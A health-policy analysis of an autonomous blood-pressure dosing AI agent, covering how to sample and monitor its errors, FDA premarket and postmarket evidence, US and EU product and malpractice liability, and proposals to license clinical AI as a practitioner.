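The 5% is an assumption, but the surgical data suggest it is plausible. MAUDE contained about 15% of the malfunctions expected from hospital studies. Its rate of injuries and deaths was about 4% of the lowest complication rate in the published studies, although many surgical complications are unrelated to the robot.

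The clinics might instead review a random 1% of the agent's actions, or 1,000 a month. Even if the reviewers recognised every error they saw, they would find one serious error every ten months on average. They would have a 30% chance of finding none in a year, and a 9% chance even if the error rate doubled.

The clinics can find many more errors with the same amount of work by choosing which actions to review. Suppose eight of the ten serious errors each month are among the 5,000 dose changes. Reviewing 1,000 of those would find an average of 1.6 errors a month. Or a second AI system could check every action and pass the suspicious ones to a physician.

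| Method | Actions a physician reviews each month | Serious errors found each month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for reports, if people report 5% of errors | None | 0.5 |
| Review a random 1% of all actions | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Review a random fifth of dose changes | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Review what a checking system flags, if it flags 60% of serious errors and 1% of other actions | About 1,000 | 6 |

The method in the last row works well only if the checking system has different weaknesses from the agent. If both run on the same foundation model, both may treat tight shoes as unimportant. The clinics should therefore keep a small random sample, the only method in the table that can find unanticipated kinds of error in any part of the agent's work.

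They should also look for harm directly. A monthly search for patients who fainted, fell or went to hospital soon after a dose change would have found the broken wrist. The linked editorial that BMJ Group quotes recommends using data from routine care to find harm from devices generally, instead of waiting for reports.

### Monitoring in exchange for less evidence before release

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices and to rely more on monitoring. It suggests repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. It also asks whether AI systems could do some of the supervision.

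Innolitics, which helps companies bring AI medical devices to market, favours requiring less evidence before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

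The first argument is sound. The agent performs 30,000 actions in about nine days, and real patients have combinations of illness, drugs and misunderstanding that no simulation would produce. But people still need 2,500 hours to judge those actions, the same as before release. Monitoring saves money mainly when the manufacturer checks less, or when software does most of the checking.

Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway, but past late and incomplete reports give little reason to rely on that. Many AI devices already have little evidence before release, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests, so there may be less of it to trade away than the FDA's question implies.

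The most important objection is that the delay harms patients. Suppose the maker promised one serious error per 10,000 actions but the true rate is one per 1,000. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a month would then make about 100 serious errors a month. Reviewers who check a random 1% of actions would find about one of these a month. Finding two in the first two months would be strong evidence that the promise was false, but by then the agent would have made about 200. In general, if the clinics review a fraction *f* of actions at random, patients experience about 1/*f* errors for every one that the reviewers find.

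A staged release exposes few patients while the maker collects evidence, although the law still counts that evidence as postmarket. If the agent starts with 500 patients, it takes 5,000 actions a month, and physicians can check each one before it takes effect. At five minutes each, the checks take about 417 hours a month, the full working time of two and a half physicians. At the worse error rate, the agent would make five serious errors a month instead of the promised one every two months. The clinics would probably know within two months that something was wrong, and the physicians would have stopped many of the errors from reaching patients.

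Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its guidance already allows data collected after release to resolve some uncertainty about a new device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. A manufacturer's promise to monitor its product means little if the FDA can't stop the product when the manufacturer breaks that promise. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data, which would put the burden on the company.

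The trade seems reasonable for functions whose errors, such as an unnecessary blood test, are found quickly and do little lasting harm. Autonomous dose changes do not meet that standard, because their worst errors may appear weeks later as a fall or a damaged kidney in another hospital's records. The maker of such a function should have to show a low error rate before release, start with a few hundred patients, and agree in advance on the number of serious errors at which the agent stops changing doses.

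## Deciding who pays when a patient is harmed

If a wrong dose from the blood-pressure agent leaves a patient with a broken hip or damaged kidneys, reporting the error does not pay for the patient's care. The patient may have a claim against the clinician, the clinic or hospital, and the manufacturer. Courts apply a different test to each, so patients often sue all three.

### The clinician

A clinician is liable for malpractice only if they breached the standard of care and the breach caused the injury. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies two English rulings on this standard to AI. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) clarified that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can find that common practice is wrong. American courts also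 rely mainly on expert witnesses from the profession.

Berz argues that a physician who declines to follow software is not negligent just because the software is more accurate on average. The patient may belong to a group for which the software works badly, and the physician may be unable to tell how it reached its answer. In Berz's view, physicians have a duty to use or follow AI only if their institution has endorsed the tool and they have enough information to judge its output. This seems right for now, but the standard can change. If a tool prevented many strokes and most clinics used it, a clinic that refused would eventually have to justify refusing.

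Jurors may be more likely to find physicians liable when they disagree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors simulated suits against a radiologist. When the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, about 50% and 64% did. Fewer jurors sided with the patient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

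A physician worried about being sued is safer agreeing with the software than overruling it. A physician who acted on this when reviewing the blood-pressure agent would approve some wrong doses, and the review would catch fewer errors. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a simulated case leaves out much of a real trial and missing a tumour differs from approving a dose. Physicians can protect themselves by recording why they overruled the software. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a physician's risk, if the physician has time.

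### The hospital or clinic

A hospital is liable for its own negligence, such as granting privileges to an incompetent surgeon, and for the negligence of its employees, which is called *vicarious liability*. Vicarious liability fits AI agents poorly because, as Berz points out, AI systems are proprietary tools that distant companies design and control, not employees. If an AI agent harms a patient and no employee was negligent, the hospital is not vicariously liable.

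A patient would do better to allege that the clinic itself was careless, for example by buying the agent without looking at its test results, setting the dose limits too high or ignoring a run of bad outcomes. In Europe, courts will be able to compare the clinic's conduct with the duties in the AI Act. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026) states that a hospital using a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to a trained person, keep the system's logs and report serious incidents. A hospital that neglected these duties would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. The same review places ultimate responsibility on physicians, which is hard to apply to a decision that no physician saw.

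### The manufacturer and the learned intermediary

Product liability covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Most claims about AI would concern design or warnings, because copies of a program are normally identical. In many US states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That is easy if the agent raised a dose despite a dangerous potassium result, since a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked the increase. It is much harder if the patient can argue only that a better model would have noticed something in the conversation.

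Software companies have sometimes argued that they sell a service or information, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's app proceed, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Software that the FDA regulates as a device should be easier to treat as a product.

Under the *learned intermediary rule*, a drug or device manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the physician. Washington's Supreme Court applied the rule in 1978 to a contraceptive device whose maker had told the physician, but not the patient, that insertion could perforate the uterus. The court reasoned that the physician knows both the product and the patient, exercises independent judgement and decides what to tell the patient.

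None of this holds if the agent tells a patient at home to double a dose and no physician is involved. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, calls for a direct warning to patients when the manufacturer knows or should know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk. The usual example is mass vaccination, where people are not seen individually before they receive a dose. The agent's autonomous functions resemble mass vaccination more than an ordinary appointment, so its maker should warn patients directly. However, a warning would not necessarily excuse a design that the maker could cheaply have made safer.

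### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

A manufacturer may also have to warn the hospital. The main surgical-robot case on this point is the Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), which arose from a prostate operation at Harrison Medical Center in September 2008. Harrison had bought a da Vinci robot and let surgeons use it alone after two supervised operations, the minimum that Intuitive required. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four. Experts later testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the machine.

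Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases when using its robot. It told them not to perform prostate operations with it on patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Fred Taylor had a body mass index of 39, while Intuitive's guidelines called for less than 30, and he had already had three lower abdominal surgeries. The surgeon, Scott Bildsten, did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate operations, but this was his first unsupervised operation with the robot.

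Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation, and Bildsten switched to open surgery so that another surgeon could repair it. Taylor then had respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued the surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital, and all of them settled. He later added Intuitive, which went to trial, and the jury found that it had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, Bildsten. Taylor's widow, Josette Taylor, appealed because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary rule, arguing that it had warned the surgeon and did not have to warn anyone else.

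The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital. State law requires a manufacturer to provide warnings with its product, and the hospital was the buyer. The hospital also needed to know the risks to decide how much supervised practice its surgeons should have. Likewise, the court said, an aircraft manufacturer gives a manual to the airline as well as to the pilots. The court held that the learned intermediary rule did not apply, because a physician passes warnings on to patients but has no duty to pass them on to the hospital.

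The court also ruled that the new jury should judge the warnings under strict liability, without asking whether Intuitive had been careless. But the jury could still consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a *superseding cause*, meaning an independent cause that ends the manufacturer's responsibility.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued in dissent that a patient cannot sue over a duty owed to someone else. Taylor had already settled with the hospital over its credentialing, and Madsen thought the claim against Intuitive was an attempt to recover again for the same failure. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision a significant and unwarranted expansion of the law.

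Causation is also a problem for the Taylors' claim. The surgeon had received all three warnings and operated anyway, so sending them to the hospital as well might have changed nothing. It could have helped if the hospital had then required more supervised cases or kept high-risk patients off a surgeon's first operating list. The majority seems right that a hospital cannot set such rules well without knowing the risks.

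JD Supra suggested that the duty might extend to any manufacturer that sells through an intermediary. The maker of the blood-pressure agent should not rely on a warning shown only on a physician's screen. The clinics decide which patients to enrol, which functions to switch on and how many physicians to assign, so they need to know if, for example, the agent makes more errors in patients with kidney disease. *Taylor* binds only courts applying Washington law, but the maker can send the same warning to every clinic at almost no cost.

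### How the route to market affects the right to sue

Some patients with a strong case against a manufacturer cannot bring it. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts treat state liability rules as requirements, because a verdict against a manufacturer in effect means that it should have done something differently. Federal law can therefore block these claims, which is called *preemption*. Two cases about Medtronic products show how it works.

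Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her physician thought the likely cause was a defective lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. The lead had reached the market through the 510(k) route. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let her suit against Medtronic proceed. The FDA had decided only that the lead was equivalent to older ones, so it had set no specific design requirement that a jury could contradict. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

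Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a heart catheter burst in his artery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, two above the limit on the label, which also advised against using it in arteries like his. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) that federal law barred his claims. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's design and label before granting premarket approval, and Medtronic, the manufacturer, could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The Court left open *parallel claims*, in which a patient alleges that the manufacturer violated the federal requirements.

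| Route to market | Example | Can a patient sue the maker under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The da Vinci robot, UpDoc | Usually |
| De Novo | IDx-DR | Probably, though the special controls might block some claims |
| Premarket approval | Possibly a blood-pressure agent whose foundation model chooses the dose | Mostly not, apart from parallel claims |

Few devices take the last route. In 2005, the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

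The argument for *Riegel* is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, while a jury sees only the patient who was injured. This is reasonable when the review is thorough and the product stays the same, but less convincing for software whose rarest errors may appear only after release. *Riegel* also means that the maker of the blood-pressure agent could be hardest to sue over the version with the least human involvement.

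*Riegel* protects a manufacturer only for the version of the device that the FDA approved. If the foundation model's supplier replaced the model without permission, a patient could argue that the agent was no longer the approved product. The protection also does not extend to a negligent physician or clinic.

### Lawsuits over medical AI

Courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts followed this reasoning, a developer could protect itself with a contract that the patient never saw. This defence would not help the developer of a fully autonomous agent, since no doctor makes the final decision.

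The two patients who had strokes after surgery with the TruDi navigation system are suing in Texas. Reuters reported that one alleges the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. Acclarent says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*. The patients must therefore establish which company is responsible for the software, as well as whether the AI misled the surgeon.

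Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Because the case involves no physician's use of the software, OpenAI cannot argue that it warned a physician who then chose the treatment. Winters still has to prove that the advice caused the delay and that earlier treatment would have spared him harm.

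Wang and Zhou's *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (2025) found no malpractice dispute over AI software in China's public case database, although more than 830 hospitals had installed the DeepSeek language model by June 2025. A widely shared report of a first such trial in Beijing was fake. Wang and Zhou expect hospitals and doctors, more than manufacturers, to be liable when a hospital's own installation contributes to a misdiagnosis.

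The small number of cases doesn't show that injuries are rare. Many suits settle privately, and a patient may never learn that software was involved.

### Whether developers of autonomous AI should pay

Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his coauthors, Danny Tobey and Danton Char, argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that developers of autonomous AI should be liable for harm from its output when clinics use the AI properly and within its label.

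The argument for making the developer pay is strong for IDx-DR. A primary care office uses the system because its staff cannot read retinal photographs, so they cannot be expected to catch a wrong reading. The developer can see errors from many clinics, improve the software and include the cost of claims in the price.

That cost would depend heavily on the error rate. Suppose the blood-pressure agent makes 5,000 dose changes a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which comes to about six a year. If two of those six cause injuries costing $500,000 each, the maker needs $100 per patient per year to pay the claims. At ten times the error rate, it would need $1,000, which might make the product unsellable. A maker that did not have to pay would have much less financial reason to keep the error rate low.

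A developer's promise to accept liability may still cover less than it seems to. In its main trial, IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, which was within the error rate the FDA accepted. A miss does not prove that the product is defective, just as an ophthalmologist's miss does not prove negligence. Unless the developer promises to pay for every miss, many of these patients would receive nothing. The promise is also worthless if the developer is bankrupt.

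The American Medical Association (AMA) wants developers to carry adequate insurance. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors held responsible for errors by AI products that physicians are required to use. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Troutman Pepper (2024) noted an earlier AMA request to Congress on this issue.

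The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from protection against liability, but its argument is good when a physician could not have discovered the error. One of its examples is a plausible AI recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The argument is weaker when the physician could easily have looked up the missing result. Complete protection would remove one of the physician's reasons to look, so the law should protect a physician only if a reasonable check would not have revealed the problem.

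### What insurers cover

A malpractice policy normally covers a clinician's or clinic's professional services, so it should cover a physician who negligently approves the agent's dose, unless the policy excludes AI. Malpractice insurers have begun to discuss AI liability with customers, as in Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, but publish little about the terms they will accept.

Other parts of the insurance industry have introduced both exclusions and coverage for AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers some losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

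If an autonomous dose harms a patient, both insurers could refuse to pay. The clinic's malpractice insurer might argue that no insured professional provided a service, while the maker's product insurer might argue that treating patients is a professional service, which its policy excludes. Before switching on the dosing function, the clinics should ask both insurers in writing whether they would cover a dose that no physician approved.

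### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles several questions that American courts are still deciding. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. However, the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change comes from an update or continuous learning, so such a change would probably bring an older product under the new rules.

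Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product acceptable.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a clinic's computers or in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. If the foundation model was a defective component, its developer can also be liable, and the patient may claim the full amount from either company. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

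Patients often lack the technical evidence to prove a defect. Once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule on keeping logs
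- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to the directive's preamble, machine learning and innovative medical devices may create such complexity, and the patient need not explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption.

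A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect was caused by an update within its control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. Another company's update counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. So the maker of the blood-pressure agent would probably be liable if it let a supplier replace the foundation model at will and the new model gave a dangerous dose.

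Several American defences would fail in Europe. A physician's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if the product was also defective, and no contract can limit that liability. A CE mark does not block the claim. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The manufacturer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence.

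The directive does not cover negligence by clinics and physicians, which national law still governs. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped patients obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Berz criticises the proposal for assuming that a clinician who acts on AI advice raises no special difficulties for liability. Without it, patients' chances of winning a claim against a clinic will continue to vary more between countries than their chances against the manufacturer.

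### One wrong dose under three arrangements

Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's potassium is dangerously high. The blood-pressure agent has the result but doubles the dose of lisinopril, which can raise potassium further. A simple rule in the software would have blocked the dose. Four days later the patient's heart stops. Paramedics restart it, but the patient has a lasting brain injury that will require $2 million of care.

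| Possible defendant | A physician approved the dose | A physician reviewed samples, but not this dose | No physician was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Strong claim | Weak claim | No claim |
| Clinic | Strong claim if it employs the physician | Depends on its monitoring | Depends on whether using the agent this way was careless or unlawful |
| US maker, after 510(k) clearance | Good claim, but the maker will blame the physician | Good claim | Good claim |
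| US maker, after premarket approval | Mostly barred | Mostly barred | Mostly barred |
| Maker under the new EU directive | Good claim | Good claim | Good claim |

If a physician approved the dose while the potassium result was on the screen, the patient has a conventional malpractice case. The physician's insurer will probably pay, up to the policy's limit, and may seek a contribution from the maker. If the screen left out the result, that strengthens the physician's defence and weakens the maker's.

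Reviewing only a sample of dose changes makes the clinic's liability harder to establish. Suppose the clinic had promised to review a random fifth of dose changes before they took effect, but skipped the reviews in the month the patient was harmed. The patient must usually show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The promised reviews had only a 20% chance of including the harmful change, so the clinic could admit it was careless and still win the case.

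The patient has a stronger case if the agent had made the same mistake before. If it had made the mistake four times, the promised reviews would have had a 59% chance of catching at least one, and the clinic could then have switched off the function. The patient therefore also needs the agent's logs for other patients. Some states also allow partial compensation for a lost chance, which here might be a fifth of the $2 million.

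When no physician was involved, the maker cannot use the learned intermediary defence or blame a doctor. Under current US law the clinic would also face liability, because the new dose would need a licensed prescriber. But if lawmakers had authorised autonomous prescribing and the FDA had given the agent premarket approval, a clinic that followed the instructions and had no warning of the fault might have done nothing wrong. *Riegel* would bar most claims against the maker, and the patient could be left with the whole cost.

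This gap does not arise after an ordinary 510(k) clearance or under the EU directive, provided the maker is solvent or insured. Patients in both places may still receive no compensation if the dose was reasonable and the product met expected standards, but that is also true of careful physicians' patients.

Congress could close the gap by letting patients sue the makers of approved autonomous devices. A state could instead require makers to carry insurance that pays injured patients, possibly as a condition of licensing the system. A maker might object that federal law preempts this requirement too, but the state could reasonably reply that the requirement concerns who pays for an injury, not how the device must work.

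## Licensing an AI system as a practitioner

Device law does not determine who may prescribe for the blood-pressure agent's patients when no physician reviews the decision. A legislature could settle that question by licensing the AI system, or the company behind it, as a practitioner. No US state appears to have issued such a licence, but academics, a think tank and a member of Congress have proposed ways to do it.

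### A licence modelled on clinical training

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) argues that device rules suit narrow tools better than generative models, which can work across many areas of medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that nobody is clearly accountable for the result when one company builds a model, another fine-tunes it and others supply plug-ins.

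Their alternative follows the stages of a clinician's career:

1. *Examination.* The model takes technical tests of specified competencies.
2. *Residency.* Accredited health systems try it out under supervision.
3. *Scope of practice.* The licence lists the permitted functions, the patients and the degree of autonomy, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.
4. *Credentialing.* Each health system decides which of the licensed functions to use, monitors the results and can switch the model off.
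5. *Retesting.* Every year the model takes updated tests, and the licensing board reviews its clinical results.
6. *Discipline.* The board handles complaints. It can order a patch, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes what it has done.

The public record of discipline would improve on the National Practitioner Data Bank, where patients cannot look up their own physician. But yearly retesting seems too slow, because a supplier that gives 90 days' notice could replace the foundation model several times between tests. The licence should therefore also require a test before each replacement.

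The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the system held a restricted licence or performed higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk functions. The blood-pressure agent's dose changes fit this division poorly because they are fully autonomous but carry moderate to severe risk. Unless the board refused to license that combination, clinicians might be liable for decisions they never saw.

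Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal digital licensing board. Failing that, the FDA could assess models before release and state medical boards could handle discipline. Developers would then not have to apply separately in all 50 states.

### One national licence for autonomous systems

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the licensing idea to agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The paper bases its argument on the shortage of physicians. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that helps physicians work faster adds limited capacity, because there are only so many physicians to help. In this view, only AI that handles some care by itself can make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

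Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services and fund it with fees from developers. To get a licence, a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and take any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined scope in that setting and last one or two years. In Bergman's example, a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians uses a licensed agent. The agent might take histories and recommend next steps, but could not prescribe without a clinician.

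The written exams would exclude few systems. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 beat the USMLE pass mark by more than 20 points on practice materials, and models have improved greatly since. The office would also need Step 1 scores, but examiners have reported only a pass or fail since 2022. The office would have to identify most unsafe systems during the supervised period.

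Under Bergman's proposal for a national licence, states would have to accept federal certification of competence but would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. A state could therefore forbid the blood-pressure agent to prescribe even while accepting that it was competent.

### The Cicero Institute's model state bill

The most detailed design is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. The Cicero Institute, founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, published version 2.0 on 17 August 2026. The bill would license the company that operates an AI service and treat that company as a new type of health care provider.

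Each licence has a class and an autonomy level. Class B is for services whose lawful use rests on FDA authorisation, and Class C is for therapy, coaching or monitoring that does not involve diagnosis. Class A is for services that do not rely on the FDA at all. The autonomy levels would apply to the blood-pressure agent as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | Would the agent need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
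| L0 | Mainly informs or advises | No, but its maker could apply voluntarily |
| L1 | Advises on critical or time-sensitive conditions | Possibly, for warnings of dangerously high readings |
| L2 | Acts under a licensed person who can intervene | Yes |
| L3 | Acts without human supervision of each case | Yes |

Class A rests on the doubtful legal theory that clinical AI is a professional service and so not a federally regulated device. The theory has some support from *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* (2025), in which a federal court in Texas ruled that tests a laboratory designs and performs itself are services outside the FDA's device powers. But the court relied partly on the idea that devices are physical products, and Congress would have had little reason to exclude five types of software from the device definition if software could never be a device. The stem-cell ruling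 in *Regenerative Sciences* also weakens the theory. The bill does not authorize conduct that federal law expressly prohibits, so a maker that changed doses under Class A alone would be taking a serious risk.

A state licensing director would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if an ethics board must review the research. If the director missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. Developers need predictable timetables, but this rule could allow an agent to treat patients before an understaffed agency had finished examining it.

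The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board with four licensed health professionals, four experts in fields such as technology or patient safety, and one member of the public. Any general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI could do would need six votes, so four members could block it. The director would also have to show that the rule was the least restrictive way to address a safety risk. The institute wants to stop physicians from using regulation to protect their incomes. That is a real danger, but requiring a supermajority makes it hard to pass safety rules for a technology whose rarest errors appear late. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of licensed AI services. Utah's medical board already complains that it learned of a state trial of AI prescribing only after it had started, according to STAT News (2026).

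New licences would normally be provisional for two years. During that time, the director could cap the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases. However, the bill exempts several groups of physician-referred patients from the caps, including people with multiple chronic conditions and residents of areas short of health professionals. Many people with high blood pressure also have diabetes or another chronic illness, so an agent with a limit of 500 patients might treat far more.

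Two other provisions fit the blood-pressure agent poorly. The company must keep a copy of each version of its clinical logic for two years, except for parts it cannot access, such as another firm's language model, so the record could lack the component that caused a wrong dose. The bill also requires malpractice cover similar to a human specialist's, adjusted for scale, for example $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. Injuries from the agent might cost $1 million a year at one dangerous dose change in 10,000, but $10 million at ten times that rate, far more than the example policy would pay.

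### The Healthy Technology Act

Even a state licence might not satisfy the federal rule that only "a practitioner licensed by law" may prescribe, because courts have not decided whether software or its operator can be one. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced by Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, would settle this by letting AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

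ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) notes that the bill does not specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review its prescriptions. States and the FDA could fill these gaps, but the bill would not require them to. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the bill premature because it covers high-risk drugs as well as low-risk ones, although he expects AI prescribing to come eventually.

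The bill went to a House committee in January 2025. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. The current bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

### Supporters and opponents

David Blumenthal, a physician at Harvard, also supports examining AI as physicians are examined, according to Hayadan's *A new proposal*. Some AI companies are seeking a single national licence, which would spare them from applying in every state. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are more cautious in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call Bressman and colleagues' proposal "a clever thought experiment" that may allow more adaptive oversight, but warn that it would be hard to decide who is responsible for a licensed system and to find regulators with enough expertise.

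Some health workers oppose licensing AI systems as practitioners at all. In *Healthcare workers warn*, AFT, a union that represents health workers as well as teachers, objects to a bill that would create a path for AI systems to replace licensed providers.

The position of the American Medical Association (AMA) is more particular. In June 2026 its House of Delegates directed it to seek laws on AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously in diagnosis, prescribing, care management or other functions. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, lists the policy's five requirements for such tools:

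- They must be part of the physician-led team and "used at the direction of the treating physician".
- They must respect continuity of care and best practice when patients move between providers.
- Their makers must have transparent data, open to audit, that demonstrate safety and efficacy.
- Appropriate regulation must apply to them, including rules on liability and documentation.
- They must comply with the AMA's existing policy on AI in health care.

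The delegates also told the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI. An AMA release on the same meeting described AI as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". None of this explicitly requires a physician to approve every action. If a physician enrolled a patient, set the dose limits and could stop the agent at any time, its maker might argue that the agent was working at that physician's direction, though the AMA would probably disagree.

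Some members wanted to go further, and a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Henry's account of the June decisions does not include the resolution. The AMA has since hardened its tone, and in November it presented a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

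But the AMA has not ruled out giving AI more responsibility. In an August framework, it insisted that physicians remain central to care (Owens 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In its October framework for AI agents, it said that agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce 2026, *AMA*). That seems to leave room for an agent to gain some authority, though under a physician and without a physician's title.

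### Whether a practitioner's licence can work for software

Medical licensing relies on each licence belonging to one accountable person who will practise carefully to avoid losing it. A physician who prescribes carelessly may lose a career that took more than a decade to build. There is little reason to expect that the threat of suspension would make a language model, which has no career to lose, more careful in choosing doses.

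Supporters can answer that discipline would fall on the developer. The Cicero bill provides for this explicitly, since the company holds the licence and must name a responsible official and a medical director. This answer is fairly convincing because companies respond to the prospect of losing revenue. But disciplining the developer also makes the licence less like a physician's. States already license pharmacies and hospitals as organisations, and those licences seem a closer model for a company that runs an AI service.

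Punishing the licence holder may not fix the fault, however. If the fault lies in another firm's foundation model, the maker of the blood-pressure agent can only add safeguards, change supplier or stop offering the agent. A company that loses its licence might also move the same software to a new firm. The regulator should therefore record disciplinary action against the model and the company's owners, as well as the licence holder.

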